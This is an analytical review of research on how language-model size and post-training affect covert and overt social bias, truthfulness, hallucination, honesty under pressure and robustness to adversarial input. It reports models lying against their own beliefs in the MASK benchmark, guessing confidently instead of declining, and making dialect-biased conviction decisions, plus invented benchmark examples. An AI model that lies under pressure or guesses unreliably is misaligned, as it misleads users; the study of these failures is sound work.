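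Perspective API gave "Boys are not good at math" a toxicity score of 0.381 and the same sentence about girls a score of 0.521. Huang and colleagues treated this difference as a reason to measure bias through toxicity, since the sentence about girls repeats a stereotype. But it also means that a model's toxicity score depends partly on which groups it writes about. Polite sentences can also be prejudiced, so bias needs separate tests.

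### Overt and covert bias

A model shows overt bias when it agrees with a stereotype, or chooses a stereotyped answer, in response to a question that names the group. It shows covert bias when its associations or decisions differ between groups even though it rejects the stereotype when asked about it directly. Many researchers call the two "explicit" and "implicit" bias, after the psychology of human prejudice. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts tests of covert bias by whether they examine a model's word associations, the text it writes for some other task, or its decisions.

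The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) tests overt bias with multiple-choice questions in two versions. The ambiguous version leaves out the fact needed to answer the question. Here is an invented example: "A retired man and a student were each setting up a new phone. Who couldn't get it to work?" The options are the retired man, the student and "not enough information", and only the last is correct. The disambiguated version adds the missing fact, for instance that the student gave up after an hour while the retired man finished in five minutes. The correct answer is now the student, and a model that still picks the retired man has followed the stereotype despite the evidence.

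Greater ability helps mainly with the disambiguated question, because the text contains the answer. The text doesn't answer the ambiguous question, so the correct choice is "not enough information." A larger base model may have learned the stereotyped answer more firmly, but post-training can teach it to choose the correct option. A model that always chose "not enough information" would get every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong, so a good score on one version is hard to interpret without the score on the other. The 70B model in Apertus 1.5 scores 13 points higher on BBQ than the 8B model, and better reading comprehension may account for some of that gain.

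Strong chat models do very well on the ambiguous questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 chose "not enough info" on 98% of them and showed little or no bias on two other standard tests. But when they measured the model's associations, they found strong stereotypes.

### What happens to bias as models grow

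An earlier study of model size drew a distinction similar to the one between the two kinds of BBQ question. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) compared sizes within three families of small models, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5, of up to 3 billion parameters. In one test, RoBERTa and T5 filled in the blank before "worked as a" and an occupation. When the sentence gave no other clue, larger models more strongly favoured the pronoun that matched the occupation's usual gender in US employment statistics.

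The other test, Winogender, does contain the evidence. Its sentences come in pairs that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "he" or "she" needs more time for a project, and the pronoun refers to the engineer both times. A model makes a gender error when it answers the two sentences differently. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of their errors followed the stereotype. In DeBERTa, stereotyped errors made up 17% of all errors at the smallest size, 29% at the middle size and 41% at the largest. The share rose from 11% to 21% in RoBERTa and from 9% to 16% in T5.

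The share of errors that are stereotyped can grow even as their number falls. If a small model makes 100 errors, 17 of them stereotyped, and a large one makes 40, 16 of them stereotyped, the share more than doubles although the large model makes one fewer stereotyped error. Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave with more bias, but for someone who uses such a model to resolve pronouns, the drop in gender errors probably matters more than the growing share.

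Dialect gives a cleaner separation of overt from covert bias. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used an existing dataset of 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". A second set of tweets had no matched meanings. For each tweet, the study measured the probability a model assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference between matched versions had to come from the dialect. To measure overt bias, the study asked the same models about African Americans directly.

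Across 12 models, the adjectives the models associated with African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans in a series of surveys that began in 1933. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. However, the size groups mix different model families, and the open models among the 12 (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) are tiny by current standards. The result still rules out the idea that the covert prejudice arises only because models process the dialect poorly.

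For chat models, the most common covert test asks for word associations. Bai and colleagues adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. The model receives a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and writes one label after each word. The score is

$$b=\frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)}+\frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)}-1$$

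Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ are the sets of words stereotypically associated with each label, and $N(s,X)$ is the number of words from set $X$ that received label $s$. In one run on 14 school subjects, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped list scores 1, an even one 0, and a perfectly reversed one −1.

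Bai and colleagues ran this test and a matching test of decisions on eight chat models. They used 33,600 prompts covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, and the two smallest, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Alpaca 7B, had significantly weaker ones, but biased decisions seemed unrelated to size. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of the four closed models, so the best evidence on size comes from the three Llama 2 models.

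Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, extended both tests to more than 50 models. They work at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. Their figures for five open-weight families show how unsteady the relation with size is (higher means more biased):

| | Sizes | Association score (%) | Decision score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B, 70B | 38.9, 61.7, 71.6 | 40.4, 91.1, 90.2 |
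| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B, 70B | 72.8, 89.5 | 72.9, 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B, 70B, 405B | 53.7, 89.5, 76.5 | 73.8, 91.8, 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B, 27B | 0.6, 12.3 | 71.1, 0.0 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 7B, 72B | 87.7, 77.2 | 84.4, 98.7 |

Association bias rises from the smallest to the largest model in every family except Qwen2, though in Llama 3.1 it peaks at 70B. Bias also differs widely between families. Gemma 2 27B has the lowest average score in the study, at 6%, while most models of similar or greater size score above 75%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an architectural change in Gemma 2 lowered its bias. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 71% decision score of Gemma 2 9B, from the same series.

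These percentages are not comparable with the scores from Bai and colleagues, because Kumar and colleagues counted only the direction of each result. A model that leans slightly towards the stereotype on every trial scores 100% by their method, although its average by the original formula might be 0.14. Their decision score also counts any answer that favours neither group as zero, which may include refusals. Gemma 2 27B's perfect score could therefore reflect either balanced decisions or refusals.

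Association bias may rise with size partly because larger models are better at the task. A model that follows the instructions poorly and assigns labels haphazardly scores close to zero, so a small model can look fair because it performs badly. The test also gives a model little information beyond the words' usual associations, and it has no "neither" option. Bai and colleagues do not want a model with no associations at all, since it would be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing.

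### What alignment changes

Post-training reduces overt bias fairly reliably but does not always remove it. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced text that favored the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models did.

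Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the effect of human feedback. When they asked about African Americans directly, the average favourability of the models' leading adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03. Neither that change nor the change in the strength of the covert stereotypes was statistically significant, yet their discussion describes models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice. The figures support a narrower conclusion, that the gap between overt and covert prejudice widened because only overt prejudice improved. Both models are closed, and they may differ in ways other than human feedback.

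*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a better controlled comparison between the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. The two versions differ only in post-training. Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts in closely matched forms. An overt prompt asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". A covert prompt asked the model to pair the words itself. The other prompts dealt with guilt and negative traits.

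| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: agreement with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Covert: "black" paired with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score about 0% in the first row and 50% in the second. Alignment therefore removed most of the overt bias and raised covert bias by 27 points.

The aligned model seems to treat "black" and "white" in a word list as colours, and English often associates darkness with bad things, so the second row may reflect that association rather than racial bias. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two words with names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the model gave the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below the unbiased level. When they kept "black" and "white" but added a prefix saying that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no prefix.

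To check this in the smaller 8B models, they copied the internal activity that "black" or "white" produced in the association task into a different prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They subtracted the change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "colour", so a positive result points towards colour and a negative one towards race. The result was 0.188 for the aligned model, nearly identical to its result when the prompt stated that the words were colours (0.189). With names, it was −0.345. The base model's result was close to zero (−0.022). When they replaced the aligned model's internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt about race, the share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

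Sun and colleagues conclude that a model has to represent race before its safety training can act, and that alignment had made Llama 3 less likely to represent it. The intervention supports that account, although 71.2% is still well above 50%, so colour-blindness explains only part of the bias. The evidence that alignment raises covert bias is limited to two ambiguous words in one model family, and the aligned model did not show this bias with names that clearly identify people. Results from Bai and colleagues fit this pattern, since racial associations in their tests were strongest for words such as "black" and "dark", weaker for names of African and Arab origin, and absent for Asian and Hispanic names. However, ambiguous colour words cannot explain the dialect results, because those prompts contain no racial labels.

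Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the association test on newer models and still found bias. They used the 15 stereotypes with the most consistent results in the original study and ran each 50 times. When the models answered without reasoning first, average scores were 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.1. Because the study left out the stereotypes that had given weak results before, it confirms that the effect persists but can't show whether covert bias has become more or less widespread across topics.

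Reasoning before answering cut Claude's score to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13. Gemini's score hardly changed, and Llama's stayed at 0.46. Llama is the only open-weight model of the four, and it had no built-in reasoning mode, so Apsel and Jones instructed it to think step by step. Its result is therefore weak evidence about open-weight models trained to reason. Reasoning made the largest difference to associations between race and guilt, and none to judgements about skin tone, where words like "dark" have other meanings.

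A second experiment used neutral words that tend to appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not weaken those associations. Reasoning therefore seems to help when it makes a recognisable social stereotype explicit, so that what the model learned about stereotypes in post-training can affect the answer. That would explain why the benefit varies so much between developers' models, but the experiment didn't vary post-training, so it cannot confirm this.

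### Do biased associations lead to biased decisions?

Critics of association tests argue that pairing words on a list harms nobody, and that a model might do it without treating people differently. Researchers have had the same dispute about the human version of the test for years, and research on models has also given mixed results. Earlier studies found little correlation between bias in a model's internal word representations and bias in its behaviour.

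Bai and colleagues tested the link directly. Their decision task asks for short profiles of two people and then for a choice between them. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. To connect the two tests, they had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in the same prompt, and fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a biased decision:

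$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+0.986\,b$$

where $p$ is the probability of a decision against the marginalised group, $b$ is the association score and $\alpha$ is a constant. Each one-unit rise in $b$ multiplies the odds by $e^{0.986}\approx 2.68$. If the decision were a coin toss at $b=0$, a fully stereotyped list would raise the probability of a biased decision to 2.68/3.68, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.753 to 1.219, puts that probability between 68% and 77%.

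This is a sizeable effect, but the study's design made it more likely. The decision task mirrors the content of the association task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how well it represents real use. GPT-4's own word list was also in its context when it made the decision, and a model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. The regression shows that the two biases are correlated within one prompt, but not that an association test could identify which of several models will make the fairest decisions.

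Association bias does not reliably predict decision bias in the figures from Kumar and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B has almost no association bias (0.6%) but a decision bias score of 71%, while Gemma 2 27B has more association bias and a decision bias score of zero. From Llama 2 13B to 70B, association bias grows by 10 points while decision bias stays the same. Association tests would also miss any bias that a model develops after training. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can form new social biases as they explore their options.

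Testing decisions themselves is safer, but the amount of bias can depend on the form of the decision. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. It answered "yes" 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, but favoured men for science when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman. Using a model to rank job applicants against each other may therefore produce more bias than using it to score each application alone.

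Hofmann and colleagues found biased decisions without using an association test. They gave models imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard American English. Real courts do not decide cases on a single tweet, so these percentages do not estimate real harm, but they show a difference in treatment that questions about race would not have revealed.

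## Are larger models more truthful?

Among Meta's Llama 2 base models, truthfulness scores rose with every increase in size. A score can rise because the model knows more answers or because it declines more of the questions it can't answer. The model's honesty, meaning how closely its statements match what it represents as true, may also change, but most truthfulness tests don't measure that. Greater size improves knowledge far more reliably than honesty or readiness to decline.

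### Knowing, declining and being honest

Suppose three models each receive the same 100 factual questions, with these invented results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Correct, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| Large model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 67% |
| Cautious small model | 20 | 10 | 70 | 12.5% | 67% |

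The large model has three times the small model's accuracy and gives half as many wrong answers. Yet when it lacks the right answer, it still guesses three times out of four. If $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $D$ the number of declined questions, this guessing rate is

$$G=\frac{W}{W+D}$$

which is 60/80 for the small model and 30/40 for the large one. The cautious model knows no more than the other small model, but it gives the fewest wrong answers of the three, and when it does answer it is right as often as the large model. Someone who can look up the declined questions elsewhere might reasonably prefer it.

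The guessing rate has a weakness because it is measured on different questions for each model. The 40 questions that the large model cannot answer correctly are probably harder than the 80 that the small model cannot answer correctly.

The table doesn't include a measure of honesty. When asked directly, a model might correctly report that a product failed a safety test, then write a press release claiming that it passed. An accuracy test would record only the correct answer.

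### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

The best-known evidence that larger models can be less truthful comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which introduced the test of the same name. Lin and colleagues distinguished two kinds of false answer. Some occur because the model has learned too little, as when GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong, and these should become rarer as models grow. Others are "imitative falsehoods", popular errors that are common in the training text. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to repeat more of these because they predict that text better, a pattern called "inverse scaling".

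They found it in GPT-3. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. These are the results on the full test, as judged by people:

| GPT-3 | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers (%) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Informative answers (%) | 72.7 | 86.3 | 95.5 | 97.6 |
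| True and informative answers (%) | 14.2 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 |

Here an answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" and irrelevant remarks qualify. The largest model was wrong more often than the small one mainly because it gave informative answers more often. Among informative answers, nearly the same share were true at 350M (19.5%) as at 175B (18.6%). Inverse scaling disappears on the combined measure in the last row, which Meta later used for Llama 2.

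Evasion can't fully explain this result, though. In a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was still 12% less truthful than its 125-million-parameter relative. Lin and colleagues also turned each question into plain trivia by changing one to three words, and on these versions larger models were more truthful in every family. The misconceptions therefore caused the larger models' lower truthfulness, rather than a general weakness on factual questions.

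The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested questions on that model and discarded any it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. On the 380 unfiltered questions, its average truth score was 0.284, slightly above the 6.7B model's 0.258 but below the smallest model's 0.378.

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, in which scores on the multiple-choice version rose again at the largest sizes of InstructGPT, Anthropic's model and DeepMind's Gopher. Size alone does not seem to explain the rise. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had always received a prompt encouraging honest answers, and without that training, scores again fell as size increased. InstructGPT's scores also rose so slowly that extending its trend line to $10^{20}$ parameters would give 48%, compared with 95% for people, although Lin and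 colleagues warned against relying on three data points.

Meta's figures for Llama 2 and three other families show that by 2023 even base models improved on TruthfulQA with size. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the original trend as reversed in still larger models. Better data and longer training may explain this. The models may also have trained on the test's questions and answers, which have been public since 2021. Inverse scaling on TruthfulQA is best treated as a finding about the base models of the time when it was found.

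Even then, the prompt mattered more than size. An instruction that encouraged truthfulness raised the 175B model's share of true answers to 58%, and one that discouraged it lowered the share to 12.5%. That gap is larger than the gap between GPT-3 models that differ 500-fold in size. But the first instruction worked mostly by producing more non-answers, and only 21% of the replies it produced were both true and informative.

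Prompts written for another purpose can make a model less truthful. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of changing a model's behaviour without retraining it, on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that altered the prompt tended to reduce unsafe behaviour but could make truthfulness worse. Methods that altered the model's internal activity improved truthfulness more, but often made the model somewhat less useful.

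### Fewer evasions, more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found the same shift from evasion to error in a broader study of models up to GPT-4. Their paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, compared sizes and instruction-tuned versions within the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, vocabulary, geography and science questions. Early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more instruction tuning gave plausible but wrong answers much more often, including on difficult questions where human checkers frequently missed the error.

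The paper's title can mislead, because the newer and larger models also got more answers right. Its criticism is that they improved on tasks people find hard without becoming fully dependable on easy ones. IBM's *Large(r) language models* points out the practical danger that users may expect a powerful model's errors to be predictable.

The largest and most recent models in the study had usually also had the most post-training, so its main finding doesn't isolate the effect of size. The evidence about size is also limited because an early model's evasions don't necessarily show caution. The smallest GPT-3's reply about the mirror avoided a false claim, but probably because the model was too weak to give a real answer. Losing such evasions matters little, except that they at least let users see that the model had failed.

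Newer models can still behave this way. In an accompanying note, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from models they could not include in the paper, among them o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with roughly 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Selected examples and a small trial show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

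### The two gpt-oss models

Measured rates are available for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both are mixtures of experts. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token, and the smaller has 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports their results on two newer tests of factual knowledge. SimpleQA consists of short questions on many subjects, and PersonQA asks about publicly known facts about people. The models had no web access. OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions answered wrongly, and the last two rows of this table follow from its figures by arithmetic:

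| | SimpleQA, 20B | SimpleQA, 120B | PersonQA, 20B | PersonQA, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 6.7 | 16.8 | 15.5 | 29.8 |
| Wrong (%) | 91.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| Neither (%) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 31.3 | 21.1 |
| Guessing rate (%) | 98 | 94 | 63 | 70 |

The larger model knows about twice as much and gives fewer wrong answers on both tests, but its guessing rate is slightly lower on SimpleQA and higher on PersonQA. On PersonQA, the 120B model's accuracy is 14 points higher, but its rate of wrong answers is only 4 points lower because it also declines fewer questions. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show that the larger model is better informed about people but less careful.

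Neither model is well suited to answering factual questions from memory. On SimpleQA, even the 120B model is wrong more than four times as often as it is right. Size helps much less with tasks that depend on reasoning than with tasks that depend on knowledge. At the highest reasoning setting and without tools, the larger model scored 92.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the smaller one 91.7%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they scored 80.1% and 71.5%. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-related tasks to its size.

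It is less clear whether total or active parameters matter more here. The 120B model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the 20B model but only 1.4 times as many active ones. Its doubled factual recall looks large for a 1.4-fold difference, which suggests that total parameters are the better guide to stored knowledge. This is a guess based on only two models, and OpenAI also used almost ten times as much computation to train the larger one.

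The guessing rate can differ far more between two models than it does between these sizes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article summarising the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two closed models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Its guessing rate was therefore 33%, against 99% for o4-mini, although a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a tendency to guess need not persist in newer models.

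### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain in two stages why models guess. The first is pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. It has little chance to learn a birthday that appears only once in the training text, and no chance to learn one that never appears. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two members of the team, argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

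The newer paper extends the argument to questions and to the answer "I don't know". For facts without a pattern, it proves that with at least 99% probability a base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate $s$ is the share of them that give the answer to a question answered nowhere else in the data. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 if they all ask for birthdays. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies in the data at one particular threshold. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, $2/m$ is about 0.005 and the last term is about 0.015, so a well-calibrated base model would produce errors at least 18% of the time.

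The formula doesn't include parameter count, so a larger model trained on the same data would face the same lower limit unless it became less well calibrated, for example by answering "I don't know" more often than the text does. Increasing size can still reduce errors that come from fitting learnable patterns poorly, but other changes can reduce them too. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, counted it correctly by spelling out the word.

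Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but it often doesn't. The second stage of the argument attributes this to how tests are scored. Most award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". If developers select and adjust their models to do well on such tests, they will favour models that guess.

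Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.5$ a wrong answer costs one point, and at $t=0.9$ it costs nine. The three invented models from the start of the section show what difference this makes:

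| | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | −40 | −520 |
| Large model | 60 | 30 | −210 |
| Cautious small model | 20 | 10 | −70 |

The small model gains no points from its caution when there is no penalty, but it outscores the large model when the penalty is heaviest. Real models would adjust their behaviour to a stated threshold, so the actual scores could be quite different.

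The argument gives little reason to expect larger models to answer more carefully. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model of any size scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Larger models guess correctly more often, but declining still doesn't improve their scores. A small model may even be better able to recognise when it can't answer. In OpenAI's example, a model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

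The mathematics of expected scores is hard to dispute, but the effect of tests on trained models is less certain because Kalai and colleagues didn't compare models trained under different grading schemes. OpenAI concedes in its article that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and gpt-5-thinking-mini learned to decline half of SimpleQA's questions while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy. The incentive to guess is more direct when right-or-wrong grading is part of training. The verifiable rewards used for Olmo 3 could encourage guessing if a program gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer.

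### Honesty and scale

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They define lying as making a statement that conflicts with one's belief in order to make someone else accept it. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. Each of 1,500 examples pairs neutral questions with a situation that gives the model a reason to state something false. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief.

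Among 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation 0.873) but less honest (−0.599). Spearman correlation compares the order of the models on two measures and ranges from −1 to 1.

Training computation is not the same as parameter count, since it also grows with the amount of text. The difference matters between generations. Llama 3.1 8B was accurate on 62.0% of the examples and the much larger Llama 2 70B on 40.6%. Within one generation, size is a better guide, as the figures for Qwen2.5 show:

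| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (%) | 20.8 | 28.8 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 64.4 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| Explicitly honest (%) | 15.9 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 28.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 23.2 |
| Lied (%) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Lies, as a share of honest statements and lies | 49% | 51% | 52% | 57% | 64% | 60% | 68% |

The honesty score in the reported correlation is one minus the share of lies. The 0.5B model has the highest score of the seven, 84.6%, although it made an explicitly honest statement in only 16% of cases. In its other non-lying cases, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief, and a model without a belief can't lie under this definition. This explains part of the negative correlation, which weakened but did not disappear when Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief. When they also ran each situation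 ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, they found no correlation.

The last row of the table excludes both evasions and missing beliefs, and the share of lies still rises from about half to about two thirds. The larger Qwen2.5 models therefore seem less honest under pressure, not just better informed. The pattern is less regular in other families. Llama 3.1 lied on 23.5% of all examples at 8B, 43.5% at 70B and 28.0% at 405B.

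A model can tell these lies without having deceptive aims of its own. Many of the situations give it a role or task that calls for a false statement, and a larger model may be better at carrying out such roles and tasks. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their examples and did not test for it in the models. Their automatic grading agreed with human labels in only 86.4% of 150 checked cases, so small differences between models are unreliable.

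Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to capabilities gained in pretraining. The closed models fit that view. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest accuracy in the study at 82.2%, lied in 26.6% of cases, while Grok 2 lied in 63.0%. Telling Llama 2 Chat in the prompt to be honest and truthful also raised its honesty score, by about 12 points at 7B and 9 points at 13B. Without that instruction, the 7B version scored only 5 points higher than the 70B version.

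## Are larger models more robust to altered or hostile input?

In the MASK tests, behaviour depended on the input as well as on the models' knowledge. Ordinary use produces some harmless changes to the input, such as typing errors, unusual phrasing or unfamiliar topics. Hostile input comes from someone looking for a version of the prompt that makes the model fail.

Looking for failures makes rare ones likely. Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of all the possible variants of a prompt. An ordinary user, who sends one variant, sees a failure with probability $p$. An attacker who tries $n$ variants at random succeeds with probability

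$$P(n)=1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500. If a larger model halves $p$ to 0.5%, ordinary users see half as many failures, but the attacker needs only 200 tries to get back to 63%. Real attackers usually do better than random guessing because they learn from earlier tries. So a larger model could be noticeably more reliable in daily use and still be easy to attack.

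### Harmless changes

A tokenizer splits text into tokens in one standard way, but its vocabulary usually allows many others. The word "time" could be a single token or the two tokens "ti" and "me". A model can receive non-standard splits when developers modify its tokenizer after pretraining, perhaps to handle new languages better. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested how random splits affected model scores in 27 languages. The text stayed the same, so any change in score came from the splitting.

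They compared three sizes of Qwen3. The drop is the percentage of its standard score that a model lost:

| | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM), standard score | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Mathematics, drop | 21.1% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Short answers (MLQA), standard score | 47.6 | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Short answers, drop | 14.6% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Multiple choice (Multi-ARC), standard score | 38.3 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
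| Multiple choice, drop | −28.0% | 8.5% | 7.2% |

The negative drop means the 4B model did better with random splits. It often failed to follow the instructions for answering multiple-choice questions, so its scores on them are unreliable.

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness improves with size and that most of the gain comes between 4B and 8B. The short-answer results fit that description, but in mathematics the drop shrinks by about 1 point from 4B to 8B and by almost 4 points from 8B to 14B. The short-answer gain comes mostly from higher standard scores, because all three models lose roughly 7 points, which is a smaller share of a standard score of 65 than of 48. In mathematics, where the standard scores are nearly equal, the loss falls from about 9 points to 7, so size seems to help a little.

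Model family matters more than size. Averaged over six tasks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 24% of its score and Qwen3 8B lost 11%, a wider gap than any between the Qwen3 sizes on the tasks that all three sizes could do. The effect also varied by language, with relatively little change in English scores and generally larger drops in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

Fine-tuning on varied splits did not shrink the relative drop in accuracy on randomly split text, which stayed at about 8.6%. Using up to 30 differently split copies of each English question raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split text and from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal text. These results concern only tokenization, and a larger model's wider knowledge might help more with misspellings or unfamiliar topics.

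### Attacks on models of many sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of model size and hostile input. It covers ten Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. Classification makes it clear when an attack has worked, and even very small models can do most of the tasks, so models of different sizes can be compared fairly. As is usual for altered text, the attack success rate counts only answers that were correct before the attack.

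Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the success rate, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two answers was less harmful, but not on spam.

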